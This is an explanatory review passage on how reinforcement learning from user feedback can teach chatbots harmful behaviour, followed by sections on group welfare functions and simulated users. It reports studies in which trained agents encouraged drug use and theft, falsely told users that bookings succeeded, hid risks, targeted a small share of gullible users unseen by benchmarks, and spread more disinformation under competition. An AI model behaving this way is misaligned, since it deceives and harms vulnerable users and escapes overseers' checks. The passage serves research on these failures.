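Real users rate only a few conversations, usually the ones they feel strongly about. To imitate this, the software counted the best-rated sixteenth of each batch as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down (ten of each from 160 conversations), and ignored the rest. A training method, Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), then made replies like those in the thumbs-up conversations more likely and replies like those in the thumbs-down conversations less likely. The updated agent held a new batch of conversations, and the process repeated until the ratings stopped rising.

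Before training, the agent behaved well apart from some lapses in action-advice. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and then became more extreme.

In therapy-talk, the agent learned to encourage whatever the user was tempted to do, including drug use, theft and violence. When one user, a pharmacist with a gambling problem, was thinking of taking medication from work and selling it, the trained agent called the plan clever.

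In the booking-assistance simulation, the booking software always returned an error that the user could not see. Users gave poor ratings when the agent mentioned the error, and the agent stopped mentioning it. Sometimes it claimed that the booking had gone through. At other times it asked for more details as if nothing had happened, or tried to make the user doubt whether the trip was a good idea.

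In the action-advice simulation, the user decided after the agent's first reply whether to go ahead with an action. Users who did so had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The agent learned to leave out the action's drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. In the political-questions simulation, the agent was fairly sycophantic from the start and came to agree strongly with even the most extreme views.

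Williams and colleagues found the same pattern in three sizes of another open model, Gemma 2. The largest has 27 billion parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside a neural network.

### Harm aimed at 2% of users

In those first experiments, every user rewarded bad behaviour. This is implausible for therapy-talk, since many people who ask for help with a drinking problem would be put off by an agent that told them to drink. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the users in that setting into two groups. The agent could get good feedback from "gameable" users by harmful means, while the rest rewarded sound advice. The agent also received notes on each user's background and character, which suggested that gameable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and that the others made their own decisions.

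Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the agent learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving everyone else appropriate advice. In one comparison, two users had almost identical notes and problems, but the agent gave them different advice because their listed character traits differed.

A made-up example shows why training produces this policy. Suppose gameable users rate encouragement 9 and honest advice 5, while other users rate encouragement 3 and honest advice 8. If 2% of users are gameable, the average ratings are as follows.

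| Policy | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Honest advice for everyone | 7.94 |
| Encouragement for everyone | 3.12 |
| Encouragement for gameable users only | 8.02 |

The targeted policy scores 0.08 points higher. A developer who tracked only average satisfaction would see a tiny improvement, and someone who read a hundred random conversations would find, on average, about two bad ones.

The agent also learned to exploit gameable users without notes calling them gullible. In one follow-up, the only difference between the groups was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the agent learned to exploit the red group faster than it had learned to exploit users described as gullible. Williams and colleagues suspect that the word "gullible" had made the safety-trained model more careful. In another follow-up, both groups had the same opening prompts, so the agent could tell them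 apart only by how they responded. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% with the others.

Half the users in these follow-ups were gameable, and Williams and colleagues expect the error rates to depend on that share. With the made-up ratings above, encouragement earns a higher expected rating only if the chance that a user is gameable is more than 5/9, or about 56%. If just 2% of users are gameable, a cue has to be about 61 times as common among them as among other users to raise the chance to that level. Detailed notes from past conversations could provide such a cue more easily than a single message, so the result is especially relevant to assistants that remember their users.

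Williams and colleagues also had a trained agent write out its reasoning before it replied. The reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. In one case, the agent concluded that a man who had stopped taking methamphetamine three days earlier needed a small dose to keep his job. The researchers strongly prompted the agent to explain its motives, and such explanations may not reflect how a model arrives at a reply. Still, a developer who checked the written reasoning for concern about well-being would have found a lot of it.

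### Safeguards that only partly worked

Williams and colleagues tested whether mixing ordinary safety training into each round would prevent this, using two public collections of examples that mark replies as better or worse. Harmful behaviour remained common even when these examples made up as much as 75% of the training data.

They also used another language model as a judge to remove harmful conversations before training. This reduced harm more in some settings than in others, and the remaining manipulation was sometimes subtler.

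Standard tests were poor at detecting the change. Williams and colleagues ran two tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language on the trained agents, and the scores were often about the same as before training. When only 2% of users had been gameable, the scores did not change. This is not very surprising, because the tests contained none of the cues that triggered the behaviour. Adding safety data improved the scores of agents that were still harmful in therapy-talk.

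However, the behaviour spread beyond the prompts that had produced it. An agent trained only on action-advice also lied consistently about bookings. A developer would probably have to examine conversations like those used in training, which outside testers usually cannot see.

### How realistic the simulated users were

These experiments used simulated users because, Williams and colleagues explain, repeatedly releasing such agents and collecting feedback from real people would have been expensive and, in settings like these, possibly unethical. They acknowledge that, in reality, booking software does not always fail and harmful choices do not reliably lead to better ratings. The simulated users rewarded bad advice partly because their instructions described people who would.

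They reply that the argument requires only a few such users. People do sometimes reward validation, rate a response before its consequences appear, or fail to notice what an agent has hidden from them. If a small minority gives such feedback, the 2% result suggests that an agent can learn to identify them during training.

That is a good answer to the complaint that most people are more sensible than the simulated users, but it is a weaker defence of the settings in which the reward was odd. In action-advice, a harmful choice led to a good experience by design, so the experiment cannot show how many people who start smoking on an assistant's advice would be grateful for it.

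The conversations also lasted only one or two turns. Williams and colleagues tried up to ten, but training became unstable and harm did not increase significantly. They attribute this to a weak training method and expect manipulation to become more effective as methods improve. So far, the experiments provide little evidence about agents that slowly make someone dependent.

### A replication with eleven models

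*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) repeated three of the settings, leaving out booking-assistance, with eleven chat models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half of the users in each setting were gameable, and a separate language model scored how far each reply encouraged the harmful behaviour or echoed the user's politics. The main measure was the difference in that score between gameable and other users.

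Larger models exploited gameable users less in therapy-talk but more in the other two settings. The rank correlation between a model's size and its gap was −0.84 in therapy-talk, +0.81 in action-advice and +0.72 in political-questions. (A rank correlation of +1 would mean that ordering the models by size also orders them by exploitation, and −1 that it exactly reverses the order.)

Therapy-talk and action-advice both involve a user who is considering something harmful, so Eshuijs and colleagues changed action-advice step by step to find out why their results differed. When they told the model it was a therapy chatbot, larger models were no longer more exploitative. When they also added explicit notes about vulnerable users and removed differences in how the two groups of users wrote, the pattern came close to that of therapy-talk. They suggest that larger models respond more cautiously to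 explicit signs of vulnerability, but are also better at noticing and exploiting a user's wish for validation when it shows in their tone.

The protection in therapy-talk came from safety training, since two 7-billion-parameter models without it exploited users about as much as the smallest chat models did. Safety training works partly by making harmful replies too rare to be reinforced. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only the replies that a model produces, and each model wrote about 1,500 replies to gameable users. A harmful reply with an initial probability of 1 in 100 will appear about fifteen times, but one with a probability of 1 in 10,000 will probably never appear, so training cannot reward it.

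In the two advice settings, simulated users also gave higher ratings to replies that asked them questions, whether or not the replies encouraged harm. Several of the larger models earned high ratings in therapy-talk with little harmful encouragement. This qualifies the earlier result, because an agent that can please users by helping them may never discover that harmful replies can also earn high ratings.

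Developers would have struggled to predict which models were likely to exploit the measure. Most of the seven safety benchmarks that Eshuijs and colleagues checked did not predict exploitation, and neither did the models' behaviour before training. The main exception was a sycophancy benchmark, which predicted exploitation well only in action-advice.

These models are small and old by current standards, and Eshuijs and colleagues leave open whether the pattern extends to the most capable ones. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian and McCarthy, 2026) found that a more recent training method, reinforcement learning for reasoning, increased specification gaming, another term for reward hacking. The tests included customer service, sales and programming tasks. This finding does not show whether training on users' approval makes strong models manipulate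 people, but it counts against assuming that more capable models will avoid the problem by themselves.

### Comfort that builds up harm

*Loneliness as a Case Study for Social Reward Misalignment*, by Adorno, Moharir and Kandala, simulates the slow harm missing from one-turn conversations. A simulated person's loneliness drifts over time. An agent can give short-term comfort, but each repetition adds to a second quantity, accumulated harm. One agent is trained on engagement and another on long-term well-being. The first learns to give immediate relief, which does not improve the person's underlying state.

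An invented version with simple numbers shows how this can happen. A woman's loneliness starts at 5 on a scale from 0 to 10 and drifts up by 0.1 every night. The agent can comfort her, which makes her feel 2 points less lonely for the evening and keeps her in the app for 30 minutes. Comforting her also adds one unit of harm, and each unit accumulated so far raises her loneliness by a further 0.02 every night. Or the agent can spend 10 minutes helping her arrange to see someone, which brings no relief that evening but lowers her loneliness by 0.3 from the next day.

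| After ten evenings | Minutes in the app | Loneliness |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort every evening | 300 | 7.1 |
| Help with seeing people every evening | 100 | 3.0 |

An agent that maximises minutes will choose comfort every time. On the first evening, an agent that maximises how she feels right now would also choose it, since comfort lowers her loneliness from 5 to 3. But by the seventh evening, she feels lonelier just after being comforted (4.0) than she would have felt without comfort under the other policy (3.8).

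In both versions, the harm from repeated comfort is an assumption. Adorno and colleagues show which policy an engagement reward favours if loneliness works this way, but we would need studies of people to learn whether it does. If comfort instead gave the woman enough confidence to call a friend, the same reward might do her some good.

Adorno and colleagues conclude that developers should train on well-being, or on a reward inferred from what people really want, instead of on engagement. Their simulation shows that engagement is a bad target in the simulated world, but it gives weaker support for the alternatives, because a real developer would have to replace engagement with another proxy.

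### Competing for customers, voters and readers

Companies also compete for users. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied whether competition for an audience makes language models less honest. Their agents wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. GPT-4o-mini simulated twenty people with different life stories, who compared two messages at a time and chose the one they preferred.

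The agents were the open models Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. In one method, El and Zou trained them to imitate the messages that most of the audience had preferred. In a second method, the agents also learned to predict what each audience member had thought of the messages. Another language model then checked for misrepresentation in the sales pitches and for disinformation in the campaign statements and posts. These are the results of the second method:

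| Agent and task | Wins against the untrained model | False content before | False content after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou found the largest increase in Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation rose by 188.6%, or about three more false posts in every hundred. Llama's posts became both more accurate and more popular. The trained agents also used more populist rhetoric in the elections task and encouraged unsafe behaviour more often on social media. All of this happened even though the agents were instructed to stay truthful.

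Some of the false claims were small. One pitch described a protective case for a watch as silicone when the product description did not mention the material, and one post raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. The simulated audience saw only the competing messages, so it could not penalise invented details. El and Zou note that real users can draw on outside knowledge and might penalise fabrication.

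The results also depended on how the researchers described the audience. When they replaced the life stories with a list of facts such as age, education and income, the trained agents still won more often. Compared with the untrained models, misrepresentation in sales rose by an average of 18%, and populism in elections by an average of 19%. But election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

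El and Zou tested one agent, a trained Llama model, on real people, who preferred its sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons. The gain of about six points matched the gain with the simulated audience. The test did not show that false claims were the reason for the preference.

Although none of these agents was trained on a measure of well-being, the study is relevant because a company that trained its assistant to be honest could lose users to one that did not, and a false post or pitch would harm people whose interests the reward did not include.

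### From an incentive to a frequency

Williams and colleagues' agents had safety training and were never told to manipulate anyone, but they learned to do so through ordinary optimisation of a plausible signal. Safety training therefore does not guarantee that a model will stay safe whatever its users reward. Eshuijs and colleagues found that the same kind of reward does not always make models harmful, since several larger models remained fairly harmless in therapy-talk.

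We cannot infer from these experiments how often this happens in products, because the researchers chose the share of gameable users, the strength of the cues and how much better harmful replies would score. In a product, all three are unknown. Developers also combine user feedback with other training signals, which may weaken the incentive. Simulated users may also be too easy to please. *PRISM-X* (2026) reports that simulated users are more sycophantic than the models they talk to, whereas real users are less sycophantic than the models.

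Suppose that 2% of an assistant's users are gameable and that 1% of their conversations involve a decision the agent could make worse. The agent could then do this kind of harm in one conversation in 5,000, or 20,000 of every hundred million conversations a day. The total is proportional to each percentage, and a simulation cannot establish the true value of either. OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering update to ChatGPT in 2025, so this kind of pressure can affect a real product, but estimating how often it harms people requires data from real users.

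## Well-being of groups

An agent can improve one person's life by making another's worse. Suppose an assistant helps a man persuade his sister to look after their father every weekend. His well-being rises by 2 points on a ten-point scale and hers falls by 4. She never used the assistant, so the reward includes only his gain. Critics of Facebook's 2018 ranking change similarly worried that a post could please the people who reacted to it and still harm others.

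Different users' questions can also concern the same facts. Suppose a woman wonders whether a man is serious about her, and both of them confide in the same assistant. It tells her that he is surely devoted, and it tells him that he owes her no explanations. Both feel better and give it five stars, but when they eventually talk, the conversation will probably go worse. In Williams and colleagues' simulation of political questions, the agent learned to agree with whatever each user believed. If an assistant does this with thousands of citizens, each may be content, but they may find it harder to reach agreement with one another.

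A single policy can also treat its users unequally. If 80% of raters prefer direct advice and 20% prefer to be heard out first, the usual formula for reward models scores advice about 1.4 points higher, the natural logarithm of 80/20. A policy that maximises this score and cannot tell the groups apart will give everyone advice, so a fifth of users get the reply they would have rejected. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) reports that standard training served minority groups systematically worse in controlled data.

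Averaging may not even produce the highest total welfare. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) considers the effect of giving slightly more weight to one source of feedback during training. Depending on the source, this might raise or lower total welfare. Standard preference training guarantees only that these effects average to zero across sources, whereas with the best possible weights each effect would be zero.

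Even if developers never choose a rule for combining people's interests, training still produces one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that a reward model fitted to the pooled labels of unrepresentative contractors contains an implicit rule that differs from society's.

### Three welfare functions

A welfare function is an explicit rule for combining several people's well-being into one number. Utilitarians add the scores, maximin uses only the worst-off person's score, and a third rule multiplies the scores. Maximin comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who applied it to the basic institutions of a society and to goods such as income, not to feelings.

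Suppose two policies would give three people these scores out of 10:

| Policy | Scores | Sum | Lowest | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 9, 9, 2 | 20 | 2 | 162 |
| Y | 6, 6, 5 | 17 | 5 | 180 |

The sum ranks X higher, and the other two rules rank Y higher. Moving from Y to X gives two people 3 points each and takes 3 from the third, which a utilitarian counts as a net gain of 3. The third person can object that the others' pleasure doesn't compensate them for living at 2. Maximin avoids this objection by counting only the worst-off person's score, but it would therefore choose 5, 5 and 5 over 9, 9 and 4.9. The product depends on proportional changes, so raising one person from 2 to 4 counts as much as raising another from 5 to 10.

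*GTAlign* (2025) presents all three as cases of one formula, which for *n* people is

W = ((u₁^ρ + … + uₙ^ρ) / n)^(1/ρ).

At ρ = 1 this is the average, which ranks policies as the sum does. As ρ approaches 0 it ranks them as the product does, and as ρ falls towards minus infinity it approaches the lowest score. The ranking of X and Y reverses at a ρ of about 0.15. *GTAlign* uses the product, partly because welfare then cannot rise while either side's score is zero. But its two sides are a user and the language model itself, so its experiments do not cover conflicts between people.

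### Comparing scores between people

Adding people's scores assumes that a point means the same for everyone. Suppose the third person feels exactly as before but tends to use the ends of the scale, so she answers 0 under X and 10 under Y. The sums become 18 and 22, so Y now has the higher total. The difference between her answers has grown from 3 points to 10, which more than triples her weight in the decision. A user who noticed this could exaggerate her answers on purpose to gain more influence.

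The other rules depend on the scale in different ways. The sum needs steps of equal size, but its ranking doesn't change if one person always answers 2 points too low, since that lowers the totals for X and Y equally. Under maximin, however, someone who habitually gives low answers will look like the worst-off person and get most of the agent's attention. The product's ranking doesn't change if one person's scores are all doubled, but the product needs a meaningful zero. Relabelling the scale to run from 5 to 15 gives X a score of 14 × 14 × 7 = 1,372 and Y a score of 11 × 11 × 10 = 1,210, which reverses the ranking. The product also makes no sense for measures that can be negative, such as MindFlow's valence.

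A developer could rescale everyone's answers to have the same average and spread. This removes differences in how people use the scale, but also real differences in their well-being. A man in constant pain would appear as well off, on average, as his healthy neighbour. Asking everyone to rate the same imaginary lives is more promising, though it requires people to interpret the descriptions in the same way.

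Differences of this kind affect training data. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that consistent and inconsistent raters gave different average scores when judging how harmful replies were from 0 to 100. In simulated panels of five, drawing only from the more consistent raters, rather than from all raters, reversed the majority verdict on 17 prompts. These were judgements of harm, so we cannot infer from them how much people differ when they rate their own lives. The proposal to maximise people's power instead of their well-being has the same problem, because someone still has to compare one person's power with another's.

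### What Arrow and Harsanyi proved

Preference training seems to avoid the problem because it asks only which reply is better. But rankings create a difficulty of their own. Suppose three users rank three replies as follows:

- comfort, question, advice
- question, advice, comfort
- advice, comfort, question.

Two of the three people prefer comfort to a question, two prefer a question to advice, and two prefer advice to comfort. The majority preferences form a cycle, and a reward model fitted to these choices would give all three replies the same score.

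In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no rule for turning individual rankings into a group ranking can satisfy four conditions at once. The conditions are that the rule works for any set of rankings, respects unanimous preferences, compares two options without regard to a third, and gives no single person the power to dictate the result. The theorem limits what a developer can do with rankings alone, which lack the information needed to compare well-being between people. When scores are comparable between people, a developer can still combine them, since the sum, the minimum and the product all meet similar conditions.

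John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem supports measuring a group's well-being by adding up its members' utilities. If each person and the group as a whole choose consistently between risky prospects, in the sense of expected utility theory, and the group is indifferent whenever every member is, then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) appeals to axioms of this kind to justify training on a reward that adds up users' utilities.

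The theorem doesn't supply the weights or show that a WHO-5 score is a utility of the right kind. If a step from 2 to 5 improves a life more than a step from 6 to 9, adding up utilities could favour Y even though adding up the raw scores favours X. Ranking policies by the product of the scores, for example, is the same as ranking them by the sum of the scores' logarithms. So people who disagree about X and Y may be disagreeing about what the points mean rather than about fairness.

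If only one of two people can have a benefit, an equally weighted sum of their well-being treats tossing a coin as no better than giving the benefit to the first person. Many people think the coin toss is fairer, and anyone who holds to that view has to reject one of Harsanyi's conditions.

### Agents that help the worst off

In *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2025) built maximin into the reward of simulated agents that gather berries. Four agents move around a grid that starts with twelve berries. Each can eat a berry or throw one to another agent, and an agent dies when its health reaches zero. In one version, tall agents can harvest only from trees and short ones only from the ground. In the other, each agent has its own allotment, and some allotments grow more berries than others.

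An agent's well-being is the number of steps it could survive without finding more food:

(health + 0.1 × berries carried) / health lost per step.

With a loss of 0.01 per step, an agent that has 0.5 health and three berries scores 80. Each agent can observe all the others' scores.

After each action by one of Woodgate and colleagues' RAWL·E agents, the software checks the lowest well-being in the group. If it has risen, the agent's reward goes up by 0.4. If the agent could have raised it but did something else, the reward goes down by 0.4. An ordinary agent in the same world earns 1 for eating a berry and 0.5 for throwing one. A RAWL·E agent earns 0.8 for eating a berry and 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 for throwing one to the worst-off agent. The change in reward is always 0.4, however far the minimum rises, so two small improvements add twice as much reward as one large one.

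A behaviour counted as a norm once 90% of the agents had adopted it. One norm among the RAWL·E agents was to throw a berry when in good health, with some berries in hand and a neighbour doing badly. These are the averages over 2,000 runs of at most 50 steps:

| Measure | Allotments, ordinary | Allotments, RAWL·E | Tall and short, ordinary | Tall and short, RAWL·E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality of well-being | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
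| Lowest well-being | 7.18 | 10.82 | 5.81 | 7.69 |
| Total well-being | 51.50 | 59.80 | 35.25 | 37.05 |
| Length of run in steps | 47.36 | 48.19 | 38.07 | 40.50 |

Woodgate and colleagues measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and 1 when one agent has everything. On the allotments, inequality halved and the lowest well-being rose by half. The groups barely lived longer, an effect the paper classes as negligible. The published settings are also inconsistent. An agent that starts with 5.0 health and loses 0.01 per step would still have 4.5 after 50 steps, yet some groups died out before then.

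Total well-being also rose, so agents in these worlds never faced a choice like the one between X and Y. The ordinary agents were not rewarded for raising the group's total, so it is unclear whether the improvement required maximin or whether any concern for others would have worked equally well.

No one seems to have directly extended the work on berry-gathering agents to richer settings, but researchers have since studied how language models share things out. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) had 20 models distribute question-answering and mathematics tasks among twelve smaller models, which stood in for workers of unequal ability. Receiving a task counted as welfare. The overall score multiplied equality (1 minus the Gini coefficient) by output per unit of cost.

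| Who allocated the tasks | Equality | Output per cost | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-0324, the best model | 0.59 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
| GPT-5-High, the lowest-scoring model | 0.42 | 44.3 | 18.0 |
| Random choice | 0.82 | 33.8 | 27.6 |
| Whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.96 | 38.9 | 36.5 |
| Whoever is most productive | 0.25 | 122.2 | 31.2 |

Every model's allocations were less equal than those made by random choice, and none came close to the output of the simple rule that favours productive workers. Fifteen of the 20 models scored below random choice overall. Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the models lean towards utilitarianism, because the models accepted a lot of inequality for the sake of output, but the models may simply have allocated poorly. Threats and temptations in the prompt could also push them towards fairer allocations, so their behaviour does not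 look like a settled view about welfare.

### The group stage in Yin's proposal

Yin and colleagues want to train an agent on individuals first and then on groups. In the group tasks, the agent would divide resources among several simulated people or seek a balanced resolution to a tense conflict, despite clashing preferences and incomplete signals about what each person needs. The reward would expand from one person's well-being to everyone's joint well-being, and might eventually include all living things. They also regard a group as a whole with concerns of its own, which suggests that any formula based only on the members' scores would miss something Yin and colleagues care about.

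They give no such formula. Their conclusion acknowledges that what is good for a group may not be best for each member, and that balancing the two fairly "remains a challenge to be addressed". They call this a non-technical issue and note that people empathise more readily with those who resemble them, a bias that an agent might share. They still hope that large-scale simulation will help find a balance.

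Simulation might reveal outcomes that nobody could have predicted, such as one policy leading to well-being scores of 9, 9 and 2 for three people and another leading to 6, 6 and 5. But an agent needs a reward before it can start to learn, and that reward already determines which outcome counts as better.

### Training language models for several users

Most language models learn from conversations with one user. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, trace this to a data format with a single "user" role and to preference training, which reduces everyone's judgements to a single reward. When several people talk to such a model, the software usually puts all their messages under that one role.

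Yang and colleagues tested 26 models on tasks with several users. In one task, a chief executive might order a project stopped while an engineer asks to continue it and blog about the progress. The model had to decide whose instructions to follow and then carry them out. GPT-5.6-Sol did so correctly 94.2% of the time when the requests were compatible and 86.8% when they conflicted. For Qwen3.5-397B, the figure fell from 92.4% to 82.0%. In another task, the models had to schedule a meeting by asking people when they were free. The best model, GLM-5.3, succeeded 80.1% of the time.

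These tests measure whether a model can keep track of people and apply a given rule. Rank decides who wins in the first task, so the model never has to weigh one person's interests against another's, as it would for a couple or a group of friends, who have no ranks to settle a conflict. Yang and colleagues leave weighing interests in this way to future work.

*Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a welfare function in preparing training data. It starts with many personas, each described by a profile. A language model predicts which of two replies each persona would prefer, more accurately for some personas than for others. The developer can replace only some of these predictions with real answers, and must decide which personas' predictions to replace.

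A persona's utility here is 1 minus the average squared error of the labels about them. The welfare function is from the same family as before, with an adjustable ρ and extra weight for any group the developer wants to favour. At each step, the method selects the answer expected to raise welfare most. In the main experiment, Ding and colleagues set ρ to −5 and added 0.5 to every utility, so the same improvement counted about (1.4/1.2)⁶ ≈ 2.5 times as much for a persona with utility 0.7 as for one with utility 0.9. Members of the favoured group had double weight.

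Ding and colleagues then trained a small model on the mixture of real answers and guesses. With real answers for 20% of the comparisons, it closed 75–86% of the gap in predicting preferences between a model trained only on guesses and one trained only on real answers. The "real" answers were the personas' synthetic preferences from the data set, not answers from people. Ding and colleagues also prove that maximising average accuracy can leave one group badly represented even when the budget is large enough to cover every group's needs, and that suitable weights can prevent this.

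The method helps an agent to learn what neglected people prefer, which is not the same as making them better off.

Training can also apply maximin directly, by fitting a reward for each group and maximising the lowest. This method, MaxMin-RLHF, does poorly when some groups supply much less data than others, according to *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025). A small group's reward is the hardest to estimate, and under maximin a single badly estimated reward can determine the policy. *SharedRep-RLHF* reduces the problem by using all the groups' data to learn what they have in common, and it outperformed MaxMin-RLHF in almost all of the paper's experiments.

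### Agents in conversation with real groups

In *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026) developed an AI facilitator for live text chats in which three people debated a policy, negotiated over money and chose a charity. The researchers first recorded 432 conversations led by a language model with instructions written by experts. The system then wrote its own rules from those conversations and the participants' feedback, while the model's weights stayed fixed. Another language model compared each new version of the rules with the last.

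The final 53 rules told the facilitator to keep quiet while people were talking quickly and to put single questions to quieter members. In 462 new conversations, it spoke about a quarter less often than the expert version. These were the participants' ratings on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Rating | Expert instructions | Learned rules | Variance within groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friction and anger | 1.60 | 1.42 | 0.81 → 0.66 |
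| Comfortable speaking | 4.63 | 4.69 | 0.43 → 0.41 |
| Felt heard | 4.35 | 4.40 | 0.84 → 0.83 |
| Group was productive | 4.09 | 4.07 | 1.08 → 1.16 |

The fall in friction is the clearest result. Liu and colleagues treat the lower variance as a sign of fairness, which is reasonable here because most average ratings also improved. Lower variance alone would be weak evidence, since variance also falls when the happiest member becomes less happy. The two sets of conversations came from separate studies with different participants, so something other than the rules may explain part of the difference. In the comparison of rules, each decision to speak or stay silent was also judged separately, so the effect of a long silence on people was not measured.

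People can feel that a discussion is more inclusive even when participation is no more equal. In an experiment by Alsobay et al. (2025), *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, an AI facilitator did raise the engagement of the least engaged members, although the groups' final decisions were no better. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) reports two studies in which 879 people, in groups of three, divided money between charities. Participants consistently preferred discussions with an AI facilitator, mainly because they felt it made the discussion more inclusive. But neither the surveys nor the transcripts showed more equal participation, and the groups were not significantly more likely to agree. A facilitator trained on those preferences would be rewarded for making discussions seem fair, whether or not the quietest person spoke more.

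## Whether results from simulation hold with real people

RLVER and NeMo learned from users simulated by a language model, as did most of the agents that learned to manipulate in experiments. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) tested whether what an agent learns this way is useful to real people.

The researchers trained copies of one small assistant, changing only the simulated user. The first simulator was a language model told to act as a user with a certain goal, which is the usual method. The second was the same model, trained further on what people had typed in a large public collection of ChatGPT conversations. Other language models scored each conversation, and the assistants learned from the scores. Then 283 people worked on a piece of writing, such as a blog post, with two assistants side by side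 and chose the better reply at each turn.

| Assistant | Score with the role-playing simulator | Score with the simulator trained on human messages | Wins against the untrained assistant, chosen by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 68.5 | 60.9 | – |
| Trained with the role-playing simulator | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% |
| Trained with the simulator based on human messages | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% |

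The first method raised the assistant's score by 20 points out of 100 with the simulator it had practised on, but people liked the trained assistant no better than the untrained one. A developer who tested only on the role-playing simulator would have seen two equally good assistants. Testing them on the other simulator revealed the difference, so using several simulators is a useful and easy check.

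A larger model trained on human messages produced a significantly better assistant, but a larger role-playing model did not. This counts against RLVER and NeMo, which relied on role-playing models. However, the assistants here had only 3 billion parameters, and people judged their help with writing, not personal problems.

### How simulated users differ from real ones

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 airline and shopping tasks that researchers normally run with a simulated customer. GPT-5.2 was the customer-service agent for both the people and 31 simulators.

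The simulated customers were wordier and more polite than real people. Of the people's messages, 29% were short and 15.3% were polite, compared with 1% and 49% of GPT-4o's messages when it played the customer. Simulators tended to give a full name, email address and order number at once, while a person might mention only a return and a first name. When the conversation went badly, people complained, while simulators more often changed the subject politely. These differences made the agent's job easier. It completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators.

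To measure the differences, Zhou and colleagues compared how often people and simulators did each thing, using

score = 100 × 2 × (smaller rate) / (sum of the two rates).

Equal rates score 100. For politeness, GPT-4o scores 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (15.3 + 49.0), or about 48. A combined index adds checks on whether the agent succeeded as often with the simulator as with people, and whether the simulator rated conversations as people did. One group of people compared with another scored 92.7 on this index, and the best simulator scored 76.0. Because the index compares averages, a simulator could score well by playing the same typical customer every time.

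The ratings matter most for training agents on satisfaction. GPT-5.1 read the conversations and rated the agent as more human-like than the people who had talked to it did, by 55% of the length of the scale. It also rated the customer as more likely to use the agent again. An agent trained on such ratings would be scored too highly from the start.

Simulators also represent some groups of people less accurately than others. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, ran the shopping tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Simulated users predicted the agent's performance least accurately for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. The agent's success rate also varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the user. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and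 Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) tested 24 simulators and found a large gap between simulated and real users' behaviour in coding and writing too. Some simulators behaved in ways that real users did not.

### Patients who recover too easily

Simulated therapy clients have the same faults, which matter more for well-being in this setting. *PatientAct* (Sabour, Ng and colleagues, 2026) describes a persistent finding that simulated clients disclose too readily, accept a therapist's interpretation without resistance and resolve their main problem within one session. Experts in *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?* (2025) found a simulated client too agreeable and too grammatical. *Beyond Compliance* (2026) adds that such clients' emotions are unusually stable and positive.

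Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, report that a simulated patient with depression can become cheerful after a few turns. They suspect the cause is training on human preferences, which pushes language models towards a cheerful manner. If an agent is rewarded for the patient's mood, nearly anything kind it says to such a patient will earn reward. In a similar case, a teaching agent earned its reward by persuading a simulated student to adopt a learning style that was easier to teach.

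Simulated patients may not be representative of real ones, even if each is convincing. *The Average Patient* (2026) had 17 language models fill in psychiatric questionnaires while playing people with a stated severity of illness, then compared their answers with those of real respondents who had the same total score. One of the questionnaires, the PHQ-9, asks about nine symptoms of depression, each scored from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day").

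Suppose two real people both total 18. One answers 3, 3, 0, 3, 1, 3, 3, 0, 2 and the other 0, 2, 3, 3, 3, 0, 1, 3, 3. Adding up the differences on each item puts them 18 points apart. Two simulated patients who answer 2 to everything also total 18, but their answers don't differ at all. The contrast in real data was less extreme. Across the questionnaires, simulated patients varied between 1.5 and 11 times less than real respondents with the same total. People with PHQ-9 totals from 15 to 24 answered "not at all" to between 10% and 15% of items, compared with at most 4.5% for the models.

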